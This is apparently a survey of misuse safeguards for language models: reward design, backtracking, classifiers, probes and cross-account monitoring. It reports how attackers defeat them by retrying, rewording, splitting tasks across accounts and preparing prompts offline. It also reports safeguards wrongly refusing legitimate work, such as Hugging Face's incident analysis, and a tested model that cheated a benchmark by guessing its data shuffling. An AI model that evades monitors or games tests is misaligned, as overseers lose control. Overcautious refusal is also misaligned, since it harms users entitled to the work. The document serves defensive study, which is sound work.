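Safe completions, the method OpenAI used for GPT-5, try to lower both the chance of a harmful answer and the harm it does. In the reinforcement learning stage, Yuan and colleagues used one reward model to score each reply's safety, $s$, and another to score its helpfulness, $h$, both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product:

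$$r=h\cdot s$$

A severe violation has $s=0$ and earns no reward, however useful the answer is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so it earns little. The model earns more by giving whatever part of the answer the policy allows, or by declining and offering a constructive alternative.

This should help against a program that varies its wording, because the safety score depends on what the reply contains. The model shouldn't be rewarded for a dangerous answer just because the request sounds more innocent. The score also accounts for how severe a failure is. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers carried moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

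However, GPT-5 differs from o3 in much more than its safety training. Yuan and colleagues also trained two smaller models that differed only in the safety method. On the biology prompts, the safe-completion model was more helpful than the refusal-trained one but only equally safe. On a broader set of about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, it was safer on requests that could serve good or bad ends, and about the same on openly malicious ones. In both pairs, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers tended to be less severe, so the evidence for reduced severity is stronger than the evidence for a large drop in $p$.

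The product can also reward a mild violation more than a fully safe answer. An answer with $h=1$ and $s=0.8$ earns 0.8, while a fully safe answer with $h=0.7$ earns 0.7. One such violation may do little harm, but an attacker could collect many partial answers and combine them.

These tests weren't designed to find rare failures. The researchers sampled four replies per prompt and graded each separately. Human reviewers rated about 90% of GPT-5's replies to prompts about illegal behaviour as safe, compared with 85% of o3's. Such results can show an improvement of a few percentage points, but the standard for 10,000 attempts is measured in failures per million.

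### Recovering in mid-reply

Ordinary refusal training mostly affects how a reply begins. If random sampling produces a compliant opening, the model tends to keep complying, so a program that keeps retrying needs only one such opening. Training a model to *backtrack* gives it more chances to stop after a compliant opening.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback*, Sel, Keshava and colleagues (2026) taught small Gemma and Llama models to write a special command when they detect harmful text in their own output. The command specifies the type of violation and the number of tokens to delete. Software between the model and the user removes those tokens, and the model continues from the safe text before them.

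To teach the command, the researchers inserted harmful passages into good answers and trained the models to delete them and resume the original answers. They then used reinforcement learning, with another model as critic. A model gained 1 point for a clean reply or for deleting a harmful passage and replacing it well. It lost 1 point for an uncorrected violation, 0.5 for a needless deletion and 0.2 for a failed repair.

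On harmful queries from a collection of real chats, attacks succeeded 1% to 2% of the time against the fully trained models, compared with 24% to 28% for the original models. Training by imitation alone lowered the success rate only to 14% to 17%. When the researchers blocked the backtracking command in one fully trained model, the success rate rose from 1% to 18%, so most of the gain came from the model correcting itself rather than starting fewer harmful answers. Scores on general knowledge and maths tests barely changed.

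The models had between one and nine billion parameters, and the paper gives no attempt budget for these rates. If the rates correspond to a $p$ of about 1%, backtracking would have to make $p$ about 10,000 times lower to meet the standard for 10,000 attempts.

The reward also doesn't favor a clean first draft over a harmful one that the model repairs. The harmful draft exists until the software deletes it, so the protection depends on who controls that software. A provider can withhold the draft from its customers, but someone who runs an open model can read everything the model writes.

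### Classifiers around the model

A separate classifier can stop an exchange that the model's training failed to prevent. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built at Anthropic, with one classifier for the request and another for the reply. The researchers wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a language model generate training examples from it. The reply classifier predicts at every token whether the full reply will be harmful, so it can cut the reply off partway.

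On a set of new jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, these classifiers cut the share that got past the system from 86% to less than 5%, a factor of at least 17. They also made the system refuse an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and use 23.7% more computation.

People competing for a reward spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None of their reports contained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. But that prototype refused many more harmless requests than the later version, so the 3,000-hour result and the 0.38% figure describe different classifiers.

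The researchers traced one apparently successful report to a fault in the software around the output classifier. The classifier correctly flagged the reply, but users could receive up to 128 more tokens before the system stopped it.

Classifiers that check requests and replies separately can miss harm that is apparent only when the two are read together. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that attackers exploited this gap. Their successor system uses an *exchange classifier*, which judges the reply as the model writes it, with the request in view. This needed 50% more compute than the older pair, so they added a lighter first stage that checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to the exchange classifier. The first stage can raise many false alarms because the exchanges it flags get a second check instead of being blocked immediately.

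In the final version, the first stage is a *probe*, a very small classifier that reads the protected model's activations, the numbers that model computes while processing text. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic on to the larger classifier. The table compares four designs and gives each one's computation relative to the older pair. An attack counts as high-risk if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

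| Design | Computation | High-risk attacks found | Attempts by testers | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe with classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is beyond doubt, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the final version were no better than the older pair, testers would still have found at most one high-risk attack in 198,000 attempts about 12% of the time. The refusal rate of 0.05% is also far below the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but most of that difference was already present in the newer implementation of the older design. (Some of the refused traffic may have been harmful, so the true false-positive rate is lower still.)

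One success in 198,000 attempts is about five per million. This rate isn't directly comparable to the standard of one per million, because the testers wanted attacks that worked across most of a subject, and someone who needs a single answer has an easier task. A single success is also compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.1 and 28 per million. No tester found an attack that got the final version to answer all eight questions at half the detail. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the two-stage version either, but experts outside the programme later did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

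Blocking the easy attacks can still leave attackers with less accurate answers. Cunningham and colleagues took two of the disguises that had worked against the older classifiers and tested how they affected Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions. It fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The difference between the two suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

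### What probes detect and what they miss

A probe adds little computation because it reuses activations that the protected model has already computed. In its simplest form, it multiplies the activations at each token by a set of learned weights and converts the sum into a probability of harm. For a model with 27 billion parameters, this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a separate classifier with four billion parameters. *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, found that such probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the protected model.

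A simple probe that averages its scores over the whole input can miss harmful text in long inputs, because one harmful paragraph barely changes the average over a million tokens of ordinary code. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that a probe of this kind missed 99% of harmful cyber requests placed in very long prompts. Their improved probe, which uses the highest score from any short stretch of text, missed 3%.

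Google has since deployed misuse probes in Gemini. The study covers requests but not replies. The table compares the probe the researchers chose with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model they prompted to do the same job at more than 10,000 times the cost.

| Type of input | Error | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding requests | Wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions that resemble attacks | Wrongly flagged | 6.7% | 14.1% |
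| Harmless multi-turn security conversations | Wrongly flagged | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Short harmful requests | Missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Harmful requests in very long prompts | Missed | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | Missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Harmful requests with known jailbreaks | Missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Harmful requests disguised by another model | Missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

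The probe did well on known jailbreaks and badly on newly disguised requests, so a test set of old attacks would have made it look far stronger than it was. It missed some attacks because Kramár and colleagues set its threshold mainly to avoid flagging ordinary users. Sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower overall error than using Flash for everything, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars are wide. They state that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt.

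Alfano and colleagues built a more elaborate probe for Beam. It has about 350,000 parameters and keeps a small running memory, so its score at each token also depends on earlier tokens. They divided recorded agent sessions into chunks, such as a single request, action or explanation, and used a language model to label each chunk as harmful or harmless. They then trained the probe on more than a million labelled chunks, and it learned to locate the harmful part of a session as well as detect that there was one.

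The researchers calibrated the probe to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In the test set, it detected 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a language model that read the text. With a stricter limit of 1%, the probe detected 65.0% and Kimi K3 detected 27.7%.

If one flag is enough to stop a session, the probe's advantage nearly disappears at the 5% setting, where it flagged 94.1% of sessions with any harmful content and Kimi K3 flagged 92.6%. At the 1% setting, the probe kept a clear lead, at 80.2% to 64.9%. Its main strength is locating harm within a session, which matters if the system lets harmless steps continue and intervenes only in harmful ones. Kimi K3 was a general model following a written policy, and a text classifier trained on the same data as the probe might have done better.

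The probe flagged 5.44% of the harmless sessions in the test set, which were difficult cases, and 0.56% of 3,217 ordinary coding sessions from another source. With 64 simultaneous users, the probe reduced Beam's output by 4.8% when it shared the model's processors and by 0.6% when it had its own processor.

Timing matters as much as detection, because a late flag may not prevent harm. The probe first flagged 28% of the harmful sessions after the first harmful chunk, and it never flagged another 6%. A late flag can still come in time, because the first harmful chunk may be the user's request rather than the model's help.

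In a replay of recorded attacks, the probe reduced the rate of unflagged success much more per attempt than per goal. An outside company's adaptive attacker had succeeded in 8.27% of its attempts against Beam. With the probe, only 0.56% would have succeeded without a flag by the end of the reply, a fifteenfold reduction. But the number of harmful goals with at least one unflagged success would have fallen only from 77 to 16 out of 88, less than fivefold. The attacker had never received feedback from the probe, so one that could adapt to it would probably do better.

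### When every retry redraws the verdict

A safeguard's accuracy matters less if a retry can change its decision. This can happen when the model judges a request and answers it in the same sampled reply. Zhang and colleagues studied a defence of this kind, called SAGE. For each of 100 harmful requests, they sent the same disguised prompt 100 times.

On Gemma-2-9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of the 10,000 attempts, but the roughly 20 that got through were spread over 12 of the 100 requests. Llama Guard, a separate classifier, stopped only 95.6%, but the roughly 440 attempts that got past it were all for the same 10 requests. An attacker needs only one success per request, so about 430 of those 440 successes added nothing.

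To check that random sampling was responsible, the researchers set the protected model's temperature to 0, which removes nearly all the randomness. They compared SAGE with SelfDefend, in which a separate model judges the request at temperature 0, so changing the protected model's temperature can't affect the verdict. The table gives the number of requests lost out of 100, first at temperature 1 and then at 0.

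| Protected model | No defence | Judging and answering together (SAGE) | Separate, fixed verdict (SelfDefend) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 → 83 | 59 → 16 | 21 → 13 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 98 → 86 | 17 → 1 | 20 → 16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 97 → 74 | 12 → 0 | 21 → 17 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 95 → 81 | 25 → 14 | 18 → 15 |

Removing randomness helped SAGE far more than it helped the undefended models, because it kept both the verdict and the answer the same across retries. SelfDefend changed about as much as the undefended models, except on Llama-3.1-8B, where it improved more. On the 70-billion-parameter model, the difference between the two defences could be due to chance.

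A fixed verdict doesn't guarantee fewer losses in total. On Gemma, SelfDefend lost 21 requests at temperature 1 and SAGE lost 12. The two defences make different mistakes, and a fixed verdict only stops an attacker from making a rare mistake likely by repeating the same prompt.

Giving a repeated prompt the same verdict every time can still allow a much higher error rate. Suppose these fixed verdicts wrongly pass 1% of harmful prompts. If the attacker never changes the prompt, the attack success rate can't exceed 1%, however many attempts the program makes. If each verdict is instead sampled anew with a 1% chance of error, 63% of the prompts will pass at least once in 100 attempts.

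The attacker can change the prompt, though, and every version is a new test of the classifier. On Llama-3.1-8B, Llama Guard failed to stop 13 requests when the disguised prompt stayed the same and 57 when its wording varied. Zhang and colleagues also tried to make different versions identical by standardising capital letters and spacing before screening, but this merged none of them. A classifier that reads replies gets new text even when the prompt is fixed, because the model writes a different reply each time.

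The counts also depend on what the judge accepts as harmful. In another round of tests, SAGE failed to prevent harmful replies to 67 of 100 requests on Llama-3.1-8B, 22 on Qwen and 15 on Gemma. When the researchers counted only replies with specific, practically useful details, the numbers fell to 24, 8 and 1. Gemma's single case is statistically hard to tell from zero. On Llama, even the strict count is 24 times the 1% standard, with a limit of only 100 attempts.

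Zhang and colleagues recommend screening requests with a separate call that always gives the same verdict on the same text. They tested only open models and didn't measure the extra delay or how many harmless requests the call would block. But the recommendation follows from how sampling works and doesn't depend on the exact counts.

### How far the layers add up

If safeguards fail independently, their failure rates multiply. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer in 1% of attempts (about the rate Sel and colleagues reached on small models) and each filter misses 5% of those answers. The table shows an attacker's chance of at least one success.

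| Safeguards | Success per attempt | Within 100 attempts | Within 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| Model and one filter | 0.05% | 4.9% | 99% |
| Model and two filters | 0.0025% | 0.25% | 22% |
| Model and three filters | 0.000125% | 0.01% | 1.2% |

On these assumptions, three ordinary filters would almost meet the standard for 10,000 attempts. A single filter would have to catch 99.99% of harmful answers, far more than any of the filters above caught in detection tests.

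The weak assumption is that filters fail independently. Filters that learned from the same examples tend to miss the same things, and a disguise that hides a request from one may hide it from the others. Different kinds of filter overlap less in what they miss. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe and a text classifier ranked jailbreak attempts less similarly than two text classifiers did, and that combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than combining the two classifiers. They tested recorded attacks, so the attackers had no chance to adapt to the combination.

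An attack adapted to layered defenses can undo their multiplied protection. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) tested an open model with classifiers on its inputs and outputs, set to refuse up to 15% of harmless requests. Standard attacks never succeeded on a set of extremely harmful requests, but an attack adapted to the layers succeeded on 71% of them.

The number of attempts an attacker can make matters as much as the failure rate. With two independent filters, the attacker's chance of success is 22% within 10,000 attempts but only 0.25% within 100. A provider that could reliably stop an attacker after 100 attempts would meet the 1% standard without a third filter, but a filter that judges each exchange separately can't count attempts.

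## Monitoring that links attempts across sessions and accounts

A provider can count attempts only if it records them. These records can also expose an attack whose last request looks harmless. If an account sends 200 variations of one harmful question and a filter blocks 199, the blocked requests make the one that gets through suspicious.

Suppose a filter blocks 99% of attempts at a harmful goal, the rest succeed, and the provider suspends an account at its fifth block. An attacker with one account then has a 4.9% chance of success ($1-0.99^5$). Without the suspension, a program that made 10,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The rule would rarely affect ordinary users. If the filter wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless requests, about the rate for the newest classifiers that Cunningham and colleagues tested, someone who sends 1,000 such requests has roughly a one-in-6,000 chance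 of reaching five blocks. That estimate assumes wrongful blocks fall at random, but they probably cluster on people who work in security or biology.

The rule fails if the attacker can open more accounts. With 100 accounts and five blocks on each, the chance of success is back up to 99.3%. The record therefore has to link requests across accounts.

### From image classifiers to language models

Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, define the two kinds of decision. A *stateless filter* decides from the current request $x_t$ alone, so its verdict is $C(x_t)$. A *stateful monitor* also uses a state $S_{t-1}$, which holds whatever it has kept from earlier requests, and then updates that state:

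$$\text{verdict}=C_s(x_t,\,S_{t-1}),\qquad S_t=U(S_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

The developer chooses what the state contains and which rule $U$ updates it. The state could be as simple as a count of blocks per account.

Researchers first developed this kind of monitoring for image classifiers. To fool a classifier, an attacker can change a picture slightly, check the label that comes back and repeat, often thousands of times. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes the usual defence. The system stores past queries, and if a new query is too similar to an old one, it rejects the new query or bans the account.

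Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, kept a history for each user and measured how close each new image was to the 50 most similar earlier ones. Two existing attacks still succeeded every time, but they set off an average of 288 and 6,377 detections. If the attacker loses an account with each detection, this is also the number of accounts the attack requires, which Chen and colleagues used to judge the defence. They also estimated that avoiding detection on a single account, by sending enough unrelated queries in between, would raise the cost of one misleading image from about $20 to about $1,500.

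Banned attackers can return under new names, so Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, compared each query with queries from all users and rejected every one that the system detected. This cut the success rate of persistent attackers to 0%, compared with 78% to 100% under the earlier defence, which cleared its history after each detection and caught less than 2% of the attack queries. However, *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) reported that adaptive attacks reached a 99% success rate against each of four such defences, including Blacklight.

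Language is harder to monitor this way. Two versions of an attack image differ by small pixel changes, but two versions of a request may share almost no words. Sabolić and colleagues also point out that only attackers sent image classifiers many similar queries, whereas harmless users often send chatbots similar requests. A monitor for language models therefore has to compare the meanings of requests, then classify each group of similar requests as harmful or harmless.

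### From a suspicious request to a suspicious group

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor of this kind to catch harmful tasks that an attacker has split across accounts. (The first author also led the study of split biology questions.) It handles each new request in four steps:

1. A standard monitor, which is a language model with a safety policy, reads the request and its conversation and gives them a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
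2. An embedding model converts the text into a list of numbers, $e_t$, chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The system compares $e_t$ with the centre $c_j$ of every existing cluster, or group of similar conversations, by multiplying the two lists together ($e_t\cdot c_j$). The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
4. If the request is fairly suspicious by itself, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious material from other sessions, a second monitor reads it alongside the most suspicious earlier entries in the cluster. This second monitor then allows or refuses the request.

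The system adds up a cluster's highest scores to determine whether the cluster needs review. Several moderate scores can therefore trigger a review even if none would have led to a refusal.

To stay fast, the system compares each request with a limited number of cluster centres instead of every stored conversation. About 99% of traffic had almost no extra delay, because only a small share of requests had to wait for the second monitor.

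Both monitors were GPT-4.1 mini with the same safety instructions, so the second monitor's improvement came from the additional context it was given. Because it runs much less often than the first, a provider could afford a stronger model for it.

### Tests on tasks spread across accounts

To test the monitor, Brown and colleagues had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, coordinate agents that ran on the more capable GPT-5.2. Each agent received one small task without the wider context. The open model solved none of a set of hard security exercises by itself, but it solved between 36.7% and 40.0% of them with the agents' help. The researchers treated the exercises as forbidden for the test but did not argue that models should refuse them in practice. They then mixed the agents' conversations with 10 or 100 times as many harmless ones.

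| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

A campaign counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. Timing also matters because a campaign may continue after a refusal. The stateful monitor intervened about 30% earlier. With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the number of harmful steps before detection fell from 37.2 to 25.4 among the slowest detections.

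Brown and colleagues report that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. The table can't show by how much, because the false-positive rates differ between the two levels of traffic. Both monitors caught fewer campaigns when there was more harmless traffic, and a real service may have far more than 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one.

False positives are also a serious problem at this scale. One of the test streams had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones. A false positive rate of 1.47% means wrongly refusing about 400 of the harmless conversations, more than the total number of harmful ones.

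Six testers then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attacks under 1,159 user names. The attacks showed that related requests could be split between neighbouring clusters, and that ambiguous old examples stayed in the record too long and caused false alarms. The final version can assign a request to several related clusters, and it passes only the most suspicious entries to the second monitor, with duplicates removed.

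The testers also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreak attempts, which it wasn't designed to do. People trying to get past a refusal reused variations of the same attack in new sessions and under new names. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when its record held more related activity from other sessions. More text within a single conversation raised the flagging rate only for the first few thousand tokens. Detecting a pipeline that opens a new conversation for each attempt therefore depends on the record across sessions.

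### The same monitor against guided retry

Sabolić and colleagues, some of whom work at UK AISI, tested this directly on their own version of the same monitor. Once a cluster contained five queries, a second model classified the cluster as a whole. If it classified the cluster as harmful, the system refused every later query that joined it. The researchers ran two automated attacks on 35 HarmBench requests chosen for being hard to jailbreak. The only feedback the attacks received was whether the system had blocked each query, and they could make up to 9,600 or 250,000 queries per request.

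| Attack, unmodified | Success against a stateless filter | Success against the stateful monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary Point Jailbreaking | 77% | 0% |
| PAIR | 80% | 9% |

Best-of-N, the blind method, also failed against the monitor. The monitor weakens guided attacks especially because they lose their guidance as well as their attempts. When the system blocks everything in a cluster, the attacker can predict each result, so the result carries no information ($H(p) = 0$ when $p = 0$ in the earlier formula).

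Harmless traffic might have made the attack queries harder to group, but these runs included none. An attack counted as successful if the query got through, whether or not a model would then have given a harmful answer. Attackers who adapted to the monitor regained success rates of up to 100%.

Sabolić and colleagues say such a monitor must group an attack's requests together, judge correctly whether a group is harmful, and avoid blocking too many harmless users.

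The monitor groups requests first, and the later steps depend on that grouping. If it splits one attack across many small clusters, none may grow large enough for a review. Harmless requests can also form a cluster, as when a class of students works on the same homework. The second model therefore has to work out what the requests are for, typically from only a sample.

This version did worst on the third goal, blocking 3.5% of harmless traffic, ten times the stateless filter's 0.35%. When the system blocks a cluster, it also blocks anyone whose harmless request falls into it. Sabolić and colleagues used public chat data and left improvements to the second model's instructions for later work, so a provider might achieve a lower rate. The original design by Brown and colleagues may also block fewer harmless requests, because its second monitor decides on one request at a time.

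The first and third goals conflict because looser clusters are less likely to split an attack but include more uninvolved users.

### Linking accounts by who is behind them

Providers can also link accounts without comparing their prompts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a case from February in which three AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. According to Anthropic, the companies wanted to train their own models on the replies, a practice called distillation. Anthropic traced the campaigns through IP addresses, request metadata, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

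Most of these requests were probably not harmful on their own, but a retry campaign that used many accounts would pose the same problem. The average account made fewer than 700 exchanges, which a busy user could easily make. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, mixed the campaign's traffic with other customers' requests, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them, so bans alone didn't end the activity.

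An attacker who is careful enough can remove most of these links. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, asks what a provider can still learn from the requests alone. Ordinary users also act in groups, for example when a company runs the same script from several accounts. A monitor that looks for coordinated groups will always find some, so it needs a threshold. Let $\psi_c$ be a campaign's score for how unusual and coordinated it looks. The monitor detects the campaign only if

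$$\psi_c>B_\alpha$$

where $B_\alpha$ is the score that the most distinctive group of ordinary users exceeds in only a share $\alpha$ of weeks.

Better software can't always distinguish a campaign from ordinary use. If ordinary groups that behave exactly like the campaign appear in a share $\pi$ of weeks, no test with a false-alarm rate of $\alpha$ can detect the campaign more than $\alpha/\pi$ of the time. With a false-alarm rate of 1% and lookalike groups in 10% of weeks, a test can detect the campaign at most 10% of the time.

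Khilar developed a monitor on a million messages from real chats and tested it on 17 later weeks of data not used to design it. Fifty simulated accounts together sent about 1,640 queries a week from a set of maths problems. The monitor's detectors caught this campaign in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms about 2% of the time. In the earlier data, monitors that checked one account at a time caught almost nothing.

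The campaign was easy to find partly because its 50 accounts made up 14% to 50% of those being monitored. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns reliably and kept false alarms rare. On a service with 100,000 accounts, 50 would be only 0.05%. The monitor also often raised false alarms when simulated customers ran a standard maths test from several accounts.

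Unlike distillation, a retry campaign should produce many blocked requests. Khilar's monitor didn't use these, but they could make the campaign easier to find. A retry campaign may also need far fewer requests than distillation, which would make it harder to find.

Query monitoring worked much better when combined with other evidence. When Khilar assumed that the provider had already identified 30% of a campaign's accounts, a search for accounts that behaved similarly recovered 96% to 100% of the whole group. The test used thresholds set with hindsight and assumed that the provider knew the campaign's size, so a real investigation would probably recover fewer accounts.

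### Split tasks and unlinked accounts

Splitting a task into harmless-looking requests removes most of the evidence a retry campaign leaves, because the requests may be neither similar nor blocked. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, distinguish the requests a service can link from the people who share the answers. Three strangers who each ask for one part of a program can leave the same record as one attacker with three accounts. The two cases differ in how the answers are used outside the service.

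One study tested ten monitoring policies on 91 harmful programming tasks and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the parts that make up those tasks. A policy was allowed to block at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. This included a policy with perfect information about which part each request would supply, so a better understanding of the text wouldn't have been enough.

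Sun and colleagues also calculated the best that any monitor could do. In the most favourable case, harmless users come back through accounts the service recognises, while the attacker's accounts are new. For small false-positive rates, the attack success rate is then approximately

$$1-\frac{\beta}{R\,d}$$

or zero if this is negative. Here $\beta$ is the share of harmless requests for the same parts that the monitor blocks, $R$ is the number of attempts the attacker can make at each part, and $d$ is the share the monitor would have to block to stop the attack completely if $R$ were 1. In their data, $d$ was about 0.8%. A monitor that blocks 1% of the harmless requests therefore stops an attacker who gets one attempt at each part. But the attack succeeds about 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

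So retrying weakens monitoring even when no part of the task looks harmful. This result doesn't apply to repeated attempts at one openly harmful request, because the request itself is evidence against the sender. For split tasks, Sun and colleagues conclude that protection requires either linking identities reliably or imposing a real cost on new identities and retries.

### Rate limits, bans and identity checks

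Rate limits, bans and identity checks can impose that cost. If a provider bans an account after $b$ blocks and an attacker can open $m$ accounts, the attacker gets roughly $N=bm$ attempts. With five blocks per account, a network of 20,000 accounts could make 100,000 attempts. If each attempt had a one-in-a-million chance of success, the attacker would have an almost 10% chance of succeeding at least once, well above the 1% standard. A ban is much more effective if it covers every account the provider can link to the same person.

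A rate limit slows an attacker. At 100 requests a day, 10,000 attempts would take 100 days from one account, but a single day from 100 accounts. A limit on all requests can't be this strict, because a coding agent may legitimately send hundreds in an afternoon. A limit on *blocked* requests can be far lower, since most customers rarely have a request blocked.

Delay also gives investigators time to act. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page describes a team that detects suspicious activity, investigates it, tries to identify who is responsible, and then bans the accounts. This takes longer than an automatic block. For example, Anthropic took ten days to map the espionage campaign of 2025.

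In a separate analysis, Anthropic examined 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. These were only some of its bans in that period. The number of bans is a poor measure of success, because one person may have had many accounts banned and still have a working one.

Identity checks make new accounts harder to open. After the distillation campaigns, Anthropic strengthened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Stricter checks also shut out some legitimate users and require others to give up more privacy.

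Verifying a customer's identity does not prevent someone else from using the account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole companies' access keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. An identity check would have confirmed that the key belonged to a real customer. A sudden change in the subject of the customer's requests might have been a better warning, but only a provider that kept a record of earlier requests could have noticed it.

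### Work that leaves no record

A provider's record covers only its own service, so an attacker banned by one company can continue with another that has no record of the earlier blocks. Companies can reduce this gap by sharing information. Anthropic says it gives technical indicators of distillation campaigns to other AI developers, cloud providers and authorities. Such indicators help only while the attacker keeps using the same infrastructure. Sharing the requests themselves could reveal more, but it would also expose the conversations of any innocent users flagged by mistake.

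Nobody keeps such a record for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately. When the attacker in the Talos logs switched to an uncensored model after a refusal, the first provider would no longer have seen their attempts.

An attacker can also do the trial and error on an open model and send only the finished prompt to a commercial one. Chen and colleagues acknowledged the same gap in their image defence, which by design can't detect an attack prepared entirely offline. Ehghaghi and colleagues found that prompts developed this way don't always transfer to a larger model. But when one does, the provider receives a single request with no earlier attempts to link it to, and only the model's refusal and the filters for single exchanges can stop it.

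Monitoring still works when the attacker needs a commercial model's abilities. In the tests by Brown and colleagues, the open model couldn't solve any of the exercises by itself, so every success depended on agents whose conversations the monitor could read. As open models improve, attackers will be able to complete more tasks without sending a provider anything to monitor.

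## What stronger refusals cost legitimate users

Every safeguard described so far also stops some legitimate work. A user who is wrongly refused in a chat may need a minute to reword the request, but in a pipeline a wrongful refusal can halt a task that has been running for hours, and whoever started it may not notice until much later.

### One refusal in a long task

Suppose an agent's task takes 200 harmless steps, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of a wrongful refusal. The chance of at least one is

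$$1-(1-0.005)^{200}\approx 63\%$$

If the agent stops at the first refusal, it completes 126 of the 200 steps on average. Keeping affected runs below 5% would require a rate per step below about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. The same arithmetic applies to wrongful blocks, so a rate of 0.05%, roughly that of the newest classifiers Cunningham and colleagues tested, would affect about 10% of runs.

Wrongful refusals probably cluster on certain subjects, so they affect some users more than others. In the extreme case, the model refuses every step of 0.5% of tasks and no step of the others. Only 0.5% of runs are affected, but the users running them can't use the model for that work at all.

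Cybersecurity can also come up unexpectedly in other work. A developer writing on the exe.dev blog left Claude Fable building a benchmark for language models and returned to find that a cyber safeguard had stopped it. Just before the block, Fable had noticed that one of the tested models had cheated by guessing how the benchmark shuffled its data. In its notes, Fable described this as an exploitable vulnerability and planned a fix. The developer attributes the block to those notes. That is plausible, but the block message gave only the general category.

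If wrongful refusals were purely random, one automatic retry per step would reduce the share of affected runs from 63% to 0.5%. Honest developers therefore have the same reason to retry as attackers do. But retrying doesn't help when the same request is refused every time. Anthropic's guide *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns that resending a blocked request to the same model triggers the block again, because the offending text is still in the conversation.

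Automatic retries can also make an honest customer look like an attacker. Under the rule in the last section, which suspends an account at its fifth block, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests has about a one-in-6,000 chance of suspension. If that person's program resends every blocked request four times and always gets the same verdict, one wrongful block becomes five, and the chance of suspension rises to 39%.

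A provider could fix this case by counting identical requests once. This would help attackers little, since repeating a request can't change a fixed verdict. Reworded requests are harder, because an honest user clarifying a question and an attacker looking for wording that gets through can both send a series of similar requests. Agents that delegate work add to the problem. Anthropic warns developers that a single turn can produce several refusals, for example from an agent and its subagents.

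### Refused help during an attack

The clearest case of harm to defenders comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into part of its systems, stole credentials and moved between internal clusters over a weekend. The security team wanted to use language models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team first tried frontier models through commercial services, but the providers' safeguards blocked the work, which involved submitting large amounts of real attack commands and malicious code.

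The team switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on the company's own hardware also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

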